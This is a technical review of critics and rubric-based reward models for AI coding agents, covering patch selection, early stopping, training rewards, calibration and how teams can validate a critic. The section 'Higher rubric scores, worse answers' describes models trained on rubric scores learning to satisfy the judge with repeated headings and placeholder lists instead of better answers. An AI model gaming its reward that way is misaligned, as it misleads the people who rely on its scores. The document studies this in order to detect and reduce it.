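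The main advantage of behavioural features here is that they apply to any segment of a conversation. However, many of them lost their association with success in Wang and colleagues' real-world segments, so a team would have to relearn how each feature relates to success in its own work.

Real-world outcomes come from pull requests, but few of Wang and colleagues' segments have one. Even a critic trained on real work has therefore learned about success from a small and probably unusual part of that work.

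## Using critic scores to choose, stop and train

An unreliable critic can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. A mistake in choosing among finished attempts spoils one task, while mistakes in the scores used to train a model affect everything the model does afterwards. The risk is in between when the critic decides whether to make another attempt or which examples to train on. The evidence for Wang and colleagues' critic is weaker for the riskier uses.

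### Choosing among attempts

Wang and colleagues' best critic raised the success rate on the mixed-outcome subset from 57.9% to 73.8%, which is equivalent to a gain of about 4.7 points across all 500 tasks. An appendix table for the full benchmark shows nearly the same gain.

| Success rate on all 500 tasks | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
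| Survival-trained critic, success only | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Survival-trained critic with behavioural features | 75.7% | 77.6% | 77.8% |

The gain of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 1.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it may come from the critic recognising the stronger of the two backbones. A perfect critic would reach about 86%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first four attempts, and going from four to eight would double the costs for another 0.2 points.

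Larger critics have raised success rates more. Shum and colleagues' final model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

Much of the gain from choosing among runs depends on the critic reading each run in full. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the critic's picks for Max succeeded 67.4% of the time, hardly better than a single attempt. The success rate rose to 70.6% with 64,000 tokens and 74.4% with 256,000. Only about an eighth of the runs were longer than 64,000 tokens, but they probably include many attempts at the hard tasks, where choosing well matters most.

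### Stopping at the first good attempt

Generating every attempt before choosing is wasteful if the first one is good. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a rule where the agent stops as soon as the critic scores an attempt above 0.5, and otherwise tries again, up to eight times. They simulated this with existing attempts, averaging over 100 random orders. For the critic with the highest Best@8, they report a success rate 17.7 points above random selection on the mixed-outcome subset, with an average of 1.35 attempts per task.

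The 83% reduction in computation that they report is relative to generating eight attempts and choosing the best. The rule uses 35% more computation than random selection, the baseline it is compared with, because a random pick needs only one attempt. OpenHands' summary lists random selection as using 8.0 attempts, but there is no reason to generate the other seven.

The gain is also surprisingly large. If each attempt has the same chance r of rejection, the average number of attempts is about 1/(1 − r), so an average of 1.35 implies that the critic rejects about 26% of attempts. Even if every rejected attempt was a failure, the success rate among accepted attempts would be 0.579/0.74, or 78%, a gain of about 20 points. The gain could be a little larger if the extra attempts went to easier tasks.

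To gain 17.7 points under the same assumption, the critic would have to reject 57% of the failures and only 3% of the successes. Those accept-or-reject decisions alone would give an AUC of 0.77, but the critic's reported AUC on SWE-bench is 0.62.

The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the 0.62 is pooled across tasks and apparently includes tasks outside the subset. The AUC within tasks can be estimated from the choice between two attempts, where

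gain = share of pairs with one success and one failure × (AUC − 0.5)

With eight attempts per task, at most four sevenths of the pairs contain one success and one failure. Using the critic to choose between two attempts gained 8.9 points, so its AUC within tasks must be at least 0.66, and it could be well above 0.7 if fewer pairs are mixed.

The results for the other critics are harder to explain. The benchmark-trained critic and the MSE critic both did far worse than random at choosing among eight attempts, yet both appear to gain about 13 points from early stopping. This may be because the early-stopping success rates cover all 500 tasks, although the paper's table says they cover the subset. A random pick succeeds 73.2% of the time on all tasks, so comparing a rate for all tasks with the 57.9% baseline would add 15.3 points to every critic's gain. The last column below subtracts those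 15.3 points.

| Critic | Best of 8, gain on the subset | Early stopping, reported gain | Average attempts | Gain if the rates cover all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | −12.3 | +12.9 | 5.12 | −2.4 |
| Survival, MSE | −12.3 | +12.8 | 4.80 | −2.5 |
| Survival, success only | +5.7 | +19.1 | 1.76 | +3.8 |
| Survival, BCE-round | +14.2 | +18.4 | 1.48 | +3.1 |
| Survival, BCE-floor | +15.9 | +17.7 | 1.35 | +2.4 |

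With this correction, the critics that are poor at choosing between attempts are also poor at deciding when to stop. The BCE-floor critic's gain of 2.4 points on all tasks would be about 8 points on the subset, just below the 8.9 it gained from choosing between two attempts. It would also need to reject only a third of the failures, which is much more consistent with an AUC of 0.62. The paper does not confirm this explanation, and checking it would require the individual scores. Until then, a gain of 2 to 3 points over all tasks for 35% more attempts is a safer estimate than the published one, and it could still be worthwhile.

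The table also shows that at a threshold of 0.5, one critic accepts most attempts and another rejects most of them. Choosing the best of eight attempts depends only on the order of the scores, but stopping early also depends on their size.

### Selecting training examples

Critic scores can also be used to choose which past runs to train a model on. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on three sets of real segments, each with 3,673 examples, and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

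| Training examples | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 233 of 500 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The critic's selection beat the random one by eight tasks, or 1.6 points. Each success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the results are independent. The true figure is probably smaller because all the models attempted the same tasks. For example, if two models had different results on 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points. The critic's lead would still be less than one standard error, while the 4.2-point difference between surviving code and random segments would be about two. These standard errors don't include the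 variation between training runs.

The result for surviving code may not be due to better work either. Every example in that set contains code that an agent wrote and committed, while the random set came from all segments, including requests to explain code or answer a question. A random sample of segments with commits would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment also did not test the main reason to use a critic here, which is that it can score every segment. Observed survival gives better examples but is available for only 4% of segments. Because the sets were held to equal size, the experiment could not show whether more examples from the critic would make up for their lower quality.

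### Why a good selector can be a bad teacher

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Common methods compare each reward with the average for the same task, so the critic has to score every attempt accurately, not just identify the best one.

Suppose a model makes four attempts and two succeed. One critic scores the successes 0.9 and 0.8 and the failures 0.2 and 0.1. Another scores the successes 0.9 and 0.2 and the failures 0.8 and 0.7. Both would pick the same attempt. But the second critic's average is 0.65, so training on its scores would discourage one of the successes and encourage both failures.

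Shum and colleagues found this problem with two of their early critics. When used for selection, the first critic raised the success rate by 4.7 points and the second by 4.5. When their scores were used as rewards, training with the first critic led to steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The two critics also differed on two other measures.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
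|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result of training | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Calibration error measures how closely the scores match actual probabilities of success. It is the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across groups of attempts with similar scores. If attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, that group's gap is about 0.3.

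Poor calibration can be almost invisible in selection results. When Shum and colleagues trained a critic on twice as many successes as failures, its calibration error on Max's attempts was 0.121, and 71.0% of its picks succeeded. With four failures for every success, the error rose to 0.299, but slightly more of the picks succeeded, at 71.8%. More data kept improving calibration after it had largely stopped improving selection. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples cut the calibration error from 0.137 to 0.067.

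Critics A and B differ in both AUC and calibration, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the collapse. One reason to suspect AUC is that a calibration error that shifts every score by the same amount has no effect when training compares attempts at the same task.

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined a critic's score with test results to reward the model during training. An attempt that passed the tests received 1 plus the critic's score, a finished attempt that failed them received the score alone, and an unfinished attempt received the score minus 0.5. The model trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when tests were the only reward. The table gives its success rates on four other benchmarks.

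| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Critic only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is only about one standard error, but the combined reward was also best on all four other benchmarks. The bad critic's harm is much clearer: it cut success rates by about 40 to 50% compared with tests alone. A good critic alone did about as well as tests on these benchmarks, which is encouraging for tasks where tests are hard to run. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the model trained with only this critic improved quickly at first and then fell behind.

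Wang and colleagues propose their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but for training they tested it only for selecting examples. The critic's AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench is below critic B's 0.669. The two figures come from different attempts, so the comparison is rough, but nothing in the published results suggests the critic would be safe to use as a reward.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

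Training on rubric scores also risks teaching a model to satisfy the judge without doing better work. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk with medical and science questions instead of code. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer satisfied, the same formula as for repository-grounded rubrics. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, marked answers to a separate set of questions with their own rubrics.

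For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

One score fell while the other rose, which would not happen if the only difference were that Claude judged more strictly throughout. The answers also changed, and late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, with every science answer running to the maximum length. This layout meets general criteria such as "well-organized" whatever the question, so training kept rewarding it.

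A better judge would solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes. The training judge may credit criteria that stronger judges consider unmet, or the rubric may leave something out. When the rubric is incomplete, even strong judges using it prefer answers that judges without it rate as worse overall.

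Both causes are plausible for code. A model trained on the rubric that missed the Astropy syntax error would have received little reward for fixing it. A judge that only reads the diff might also reward a branch that appears to handle an edge case but never runs. When rubrics were used only to choose among patches, a cheaper judge did almost as well as a better one. That may not hold in training, where the model makes thousands of attempts, any of which could exploit a weakness in the judge.

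The risk may grow as agents improve. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues from theory that this kind of failure depends on whether the reward can separate excellent answers from merely great ones. Gerek and colleagues' rubrics already did poorly at separating the strongest system's passing patches from its failing ones.

### Changing the checklist at every step

Yang and colleagues try to discourage shortcuts by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria. They call this rubric dropout, and Scale Labs presented it in September 2026 as a one-line fix. All attempts at the same question are marked on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable, and at least three criteria always stay in. A layout that satisfies only the "well-organized" criterion gets no reward on steps that omit it, while an answer that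 is better in many ways still scores well on the remaining criteria.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

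Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Using the model from its best step would have worked better, since the peak without dropout is 10 points above the later average with dropout. Finding that step requires a stronger judge to check the model regularly. The two methods can be combined.

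The medical gains are also uncertain, because almost every result comes from a single training run. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the medical score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. For the larger model, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

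Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens the method. If two criteria are near-duplicates and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and both subjects. The largest gain depends on which runs are compared, because ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.

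The same weakness could affect repository-grounded rubrics. In the matplotlib example, four criteria required the patch to set `self.figure`, and ordinary dropout would usually keep at least one of them.

### Letting tests set the order

Coding tasks with tests offer a stronger safeguard, because the reward can limit how much a judge's opinion counts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one such method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding. When tests are the only reward and every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing, however close some attempts came. Behavioral Self-Rewarding addresses this common problem.

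The method has the model that is being trained compare its own attempts, but only attempts at the same task with the same test result:

1. The model reads shortened records of two attempts, without the agent's private reasoning, along with the task and the human fix. The agent itself never sees the fix.
2. It chooses the better attempt and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. For failed attempts, it looks for useful progress, such as searching the right files or making sensible edits.
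3. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a score q between −1 and 1 for each attempt, with small differences set to 0.

A failed attempt receives a reward of a0·q, and a passing one receives 1 + a1·q. The researchers require that a0 + a1 be less than 1, so every passing attempt gets more than any failed one. In the main experiments, a0 was 0.15 and a1 was 0, so failed attempts received between −0.15 and 0.15 and every passing attempt received 1.

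Shum and colleagues' combined reward also ranks passing attempts above failing ones, apart from a possible tie at the extremes, but the margin can be small. For example, a passing attempt with a critic score of 0.1 gets 1.1, while a failing one with a score of 0.9 gets 0.9. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, the margin is at least 0.85.

After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with their method, against 32.1% with training on tests alone. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures after 270 steps were 35.5% and 34.4%. Repeated evaluations of the same model had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points, so the larger model's gain could be noise. The researchers also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with random rewards of the same size for failed attempts. After 270 steps, it solved 30.9% of tasks, against 31.0% with tests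 alone and 33.2% with the real comparisons, which suggests that the comparisons contain useful information.

Ranking the passing attempts as well as the failing ones did not help further. With both groups ranked, the success rate was 33.1%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries fell from 46.6% to 44.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that agents can reach good results by messy routes. Judgements of behaviour seem more useful for identifying the failures that came closest to passing than for ranking successes by tidiness.

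The method still depends on the tests. If a faulty test rejects a good patch, the patch will rank below every patch that passes, however highly the model rates it. The comparisons also use the human fix, so this version works only on tasks that someone has already solved.

### Critics in live development

Wang and colleagues trained their critic on real work but measured all of its practical gains on SWE-bench. On real segments, they measured only how well it predicts outcomes. The BCE-floor critic accepted 87% of the successful segments, and 60% of the segments it accepted were successful, compared with 54% of all segments.

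These figures suggest that if the critic blocked work from reaching a developer, it would reject roughly 22% of segments, and about a third of those would have been successes. That may be acceptable if a rejection only makes the agent check its work again, but discarding the work would waste many successful segments.

Companies already use critics in live products. OpenHands turns its critic on automatically for customers who buy model access through its service, although it labels the feature "highly experimental". Wang and Smith pair it with an automated review of every pull request. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* describes a critic in Google's coding agent Jules that flags problems in a finished patch, such as a logic error that the tests miss. Jules then revises the patch before submitting it. Google's aims include fewer poor pull requests and better test coverage.

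To find out whether a critic achieves such aims, a company has to compare similar work done with and without it. Meta made this comparison in its trial of Wink, and developers intervened slightly less often with Wink running. But Wink gives the agent specific advice, so a critic that only returns a score might help less.

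## Testing a critic on one's own repositories

A team can test a critic on its own past work before letting it affect live development. The test needs old tasks, several new attempts at each, and a verdict on every attempt from a source other than the critic. Getting the verdicts usually takes the most effort, so it helps to work out in advance how many the test needs.

### Recreating past tasks

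Gerek and colleagues build each task from the text of a resolved issue and a copy of the repository from just before the change that resolved it. The copy leaves out the version-control history, which contains the solution. A team testing a critic on its own repositories should give the coding agent the same kind of copy and block the agent's access to the live repository.

A random sample of resolved issues is better than a hand-picked one, but it leaves out abandoned work and work that never had an issue. The team can add such tasks from its agent logs and write a request for each, using only what the developer knew at the start.

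The agent then attempts each task several times with its usual settings. An AUC within tasks can be computed only for tasks with at least one success and one failure, and many tasks will not have both. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, only 148 of 500 benchmark tasks had mixed results after eight attempts. At that rate, a team that wants 100 usable tasks would have to run nearly 340.

Adding a weaker agent would produce more failures, but the critic could then score well just by telling the two agents apart. The AUC should therefore compare only attempts by the same agent and backbone.

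### Labels from outside the critic

If the team wants to predict acceptance, its own maintainers are the best source of labels. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study of 296 agent patches described earlier, is a good example to follow.

As in that study, a team can hide who wrote each patch and mix in a few dozen merged human patches to see how often its reviewers reject acceptable work. The reviewers should not see the critic's scores, and two of them should judge some of the same attempts to show how often they disagree. The model behind the critic should not supply the labels, since the AUC would then partly measure the model's consistency with itself.

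Reviewing 400 attempts at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. Tests can reduce this, because an attempt that fails a test the team trusts needs no review. Merge decisions and code survival take even less work to use, but because of the weaknesses described earlier, they are better for a first look than for a final decision.

Old review comments can also be used to test a critic. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, tested its own code-review agent. Existing benchmarks did not reflect the company's internal review standards, so it turned comments by trusted reviewers in its main repository into specific problems that the agent should find.

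### How many attempts are enough

With 50 successes and 50 failures, the AUC of a critic that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.058, so it will fall within about 0.11 of 0.5 in 95% of tests. With 200 of each, the margin is about 0.06.

| | 50 successes, 50 failures | 200 successes, 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range for a critic that guesses | 0.39–0.61 | 0.44–0.56 |
| True AUC that has an 80% chance of landing above this range | 0.66 | 0.58 |
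| Significant difference between two critics whose errors are unrelated | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Significant difference if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the survival-trained critic's 0.69 is the only AUC OpenHands lists for real work that would be distinguishable from guessing. With 200 of each, the merge-trained critic's 0.58 would also be distinguishable, but only barely.

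Two critics being compared should always score the same attempts. Their errors are then likely to be correlated, which makes the measured difference between the critics more precise. Even so, detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 700 successful attempts and 700 failed ones, so a small local test can't rank two decent critics, though it can identify a useless one.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Attempts at the same task share an issue and often a rubric, so one bad criterion can spoil the scores of all of them. If T is the number of tasks, σ is how much the critic's true AUC varies between tasks (as a standard deviation), and v is the variance that comes from having few attempts at each task, then the average AUC within tasks has a standard error of about

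√( (σ² + v) / T )

Suppose σ is 0.2 and the team can label 200 attempts, half of them successes. If the attempts are spread over 50 tasks, with two successes and two failures per task, the standard error is about 0.054. With only ten tasks, and ten successes and ten failures per task, it is 0.076. Even unlimited attempts at those ten tasks would leave a standard error of 0.063, because more attempts reduce only v.

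In practice, σ is unknown, and the easiest way to get a realistic interval is to resample whole tasks. The team randomly draws as many tasks as the original sample contains, with replacement, recalculates the average AUC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% interval.

### Setting a threshold

A critic that accepts or rejects work also needs a threshold. The team should choose it on one half of the tasks and test it on the other, because a threshold chosen and tested on the same data will look better than it is. All attempts at a task should stay in the same half.

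The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If accepting a bad patch costs B and rejecting a good one costs R, accepting is cheaper whenever the chance of success is above

B / (B + R)

If a bad patch wastes an hour of developers' time and a needless retry wastes the equivalent of 20 minutes, the break-even point is 60/80, or 0.75. This number can be used directly as a threshold only if the critic's scores are accurate probabilities. Rubric scores are not probabilities, and a trained critic's scores often need correcting. It is safer to try a range of thresholds on the first half and keep the one whose mistakes waste the least time in total.

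On the second half, the team should report what share of attempts the critic accepts and what share of those are good. If it accepts 100 attempts and 80 are good, the standard error of that 80% is 4 percentage points.

The test has to be repeated when the agent or its backbone changes, because a threshold that works for one system may not work for another. In Gerek and colleagues' results, the weakest system's passing patches scored about 0.84 on average and its failing ones about 0.36, so a threshold of 0.6 would have separated them fairly well. The strongest system's failing patches averaged nearly 0.8, so the same threshold would probably have accepted most of them.

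### From 20,000 sessions to 129 tasks

*Trace2Eval* is the most detailed published example of building such a test from real work. It was made to compare coding agents, but its rubric and judge together form a critic, and the researchers compared that critic's judgments with people's.

The starting set was about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each session by type of task, technical field, setting and the user's role. A program then picked 300 sessions whose mix of labels matched the full set. The model voted five times on whether each candidate was clear, difficult enough and possible to recreate, and people decided the close cases, which left 129 tasks.

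The labels also show how unusual SWE-bench's tasks are. The researchers compared the sessions with 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro.

| | SWE-bench tasks | Real coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Programming of any kind | 100% | 53.1% |
| Bug fixing | 67.4% | 13.8% |
| User is a software developer | 81.5% | 68.0% |

The first two rows cover only sessions with a task label, about half of the total, so the real mix of tasks is uncertain. Even so, the difference in the share of bug fixes is too large to ignore. Doing well on SWE-bench mainly shows that a critic can judge bug fixes, which made up about one in seven of the labelled requests.

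The final 129 tasks are also not a random sample of real work, because the screening removed trivial edits and anything that depended on missing private files or internal systems. Such work could be a large share of what people in a company ask agents to do.

The researchers had only the session logs, so they had to rebuild each user's files and software. Claude Opus 4.6 restored the file contents that appeared in the log, downloaded public data, and wrote plausible replacements for what was missing. It also inferred what software was already installed when the session began. For example, if a session used a package before installing it, the package must already have been there.

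To check the rebuilt files, the researchers reran the original tool calls in order and had a model compare the outputs with the log. The match averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 132 test cases. Human reviewers accepted 38 of the 46 rebuilt file sets they assessed, but some tasks still lacked core files after human checks.

A team with its own version-control history can skip most of the file recovery, but it may still have to recreate uncommitted changes, local settings and old versions of services. Replaying a logged session is a good way to check whether it has succeeded.

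### Agreement between the judge and people

The rubric has eleven dimensions, based on the reasons people gave for preferring one piece of agent work over another. Each dimension gets a score of 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. The judge can assess seven dimensions from the source code, but the other four require running the program or looking at its interface.

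Two developers independently scored 56 pieces of work. A third developer read their scores and reasons, inspected the work, and set the final human scores. The researchers used these final scores to refine the judge's instructions. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two developers and the judge's average kappa with each of them.

| Dimension | Weight | Developer with developer | Judge with developer |
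|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement implementation | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Code execution | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Robustness | 10% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Data authenticity | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Architecture | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Interface and interaction | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Time and memory use | 5% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Repair cost | 5% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Information presentation | 5% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
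| Feature richness | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | | 0.34 | 0.14 |

On architecture and data authenticity, the judge agrees with the developers about as well as they agree with each other. The same is true on readability, but only because the developers also agree little with each other. The judge does much worse on requirement implementation, the dimension with the most weight.

The judge's average kappa against the final human scores is 0.17, and the developers' is 0.54. The comparison favours the developers, since the third person had read their scores. The researchers also tuned the judge against the same final scores, so its kappa may be lower on new work.

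The researchers emphasise a more flattering result. The judge agreed with the final scores 93.0% of the time on whether a piece of work deserved more than a 0, compared with 92.9% for the developers. But if little of the work deserves a 0, a judge that never gives one will also agree most of the time. A team that checks its own judge should report kappa for each dimension and drop or rewrite any dimension on which its own people can't agree.

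### Why higher scores after feedback prove little

The researchers also turned the judge's criticisms into instructions and had each agent revise its work accordingly. Across 19 combinations of model and agent program, the average score rose by 10.05 points on a 100-point scale. They present this as evidence that the rubric is valid.

Part of the gain came from having another try. When agents received only the original request again, their scores rose by an average of 4.3 points, so the feedback added about 5.8. The same judge found the faults and scored the repairs, using the same rubric, so fixing the flagged faults would usually raise an agent's score even if they didn't matter to the user.

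Some of the improvements were clearly real. One login service did not compile before the feedback, but afterwards it built and answered login requests. Compiler output and server responses are better evidence than the service's rise from 47 to 98 points, because they don't depend on the rubric. A stronger test of the rubric as a whole would be to have people who had never seen it compare revisions made with and without feedback, not knowing which was which.

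In all 38 rows of published results, code execution scores 2.0 points below requirement implementation, for every model, before and after revision. Separate measurements would almost never produce the same gap every time, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing models on individual dimensions.

### From a benchmark to live pull requests

GitHub has gone further and tested a benchmark gain in production. Its system, Copilot code review, comments on pull requests instead of scoring them, but a team could test a critic the same way. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes using both internal tests on known code problems and signals from real pull requests, such as developers' feedback.

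*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, October 2026) introduced a public benchmark for code-review agents, unrelated to LangChain's benchmark of the same name. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, the benchmark has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. Its list of known problems comes from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. An AI judge scores every agent and can give credit for valid problems missing from the list.

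GitHub used the benchmark to test a cheaper version of its reviewer that combines several independent runs into one review. The benchmark scores improved, though Help Net Security gives no figure. GitHub then compared the new version with the existing single reviewer in production.

| Production measure | Relative change | How GitHub measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that led to code changes | +8% | An AI model judged whether each comment had prompted a change |
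| Share of problems found (recall) | +13.6% | By how much additional human review was still needed |
| Cost per review | −8% | |

The benchmark improvement therefore carried over to production, at least in direction, but the production measures have weaknesses. The AI model could count a change the developer had already planned as a response to the comment. Less human review could mean that the system found more problems, or that people trusted it and looked less carefully.

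A later result is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together found 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up. Both had a budget of $3 per review.

GitHub tested two products in live experiments on 1.4 million pull requests. Lite uses four reviewers, while Balanced uses three and another that checks their findings. GitHub estimates that Lite found 57% of problems at a median cost of $0.19, and Balanced found 61% at $1.18. These products differ from the pair of models in the benchmark comparison, so the live figures do not directly confirm the 4.9-point gain.

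A team can run a smaller trial by showing the critic's score on a random half of its pull requests and comparing the quality of the two halves. The people judging quality should not know which half a pull request was in. The team would need about 290 pull requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of acceptable pull requests from 70% to 80%. Smaller effects would take much longer to detect.

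### Signs that a critic is failing

Accepting nearly everything is a warning sign, but a critic that does so can still have a high F1. The acceptance rate and the overall success rate should therefore always appear next to the precision.

A critic's scores can also depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the patch or the model that wrote it. To check for length, the team can rank the attempts by number of changed lines alone and calculate the AUC within tasks. If this ranking does as well as the critic, the critic may be doing little more than giving short patches higher scores. To check for the effect of the model, the team can compare the average scores of each model's successful attempts. If one model's successes average 0.8 and another's 0.6 on the same tasks, the critic is probably scoring the first model's style higher.

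A team can also swap the order of two patches, or rename a few variables, and see whether the critic's verdict changes. In research cited by Gerek and colleagues, some judges that compared two patches changed their choice when the order was reversed. Others, which judged standalone functions, changed correct verdicts after rewrites that left the code's behaviour the same.

If the critic uses rubrics, the team should also score the merged human fix for each task and have someone look into every must-have criterion the fix fails. After rewriting a rubric, the team has to rescore every attempt at that task.

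A critic may become less accurate over time. To check for this, the team can keep a fixed set of labelled attempts and score them again every month. If the scores change, the judge or its settings have probably changed. If they stay the same but the critic does worse on newly labelled work, the more likely cause is a change in the agent, the tasks or the reviewers' standards.

Small monthly samples will not reliably show a decline in a critic's AUC. If each month's sample has 50 successes and 50 failures, a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 between two months is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 200 of each, it is about 2.7.
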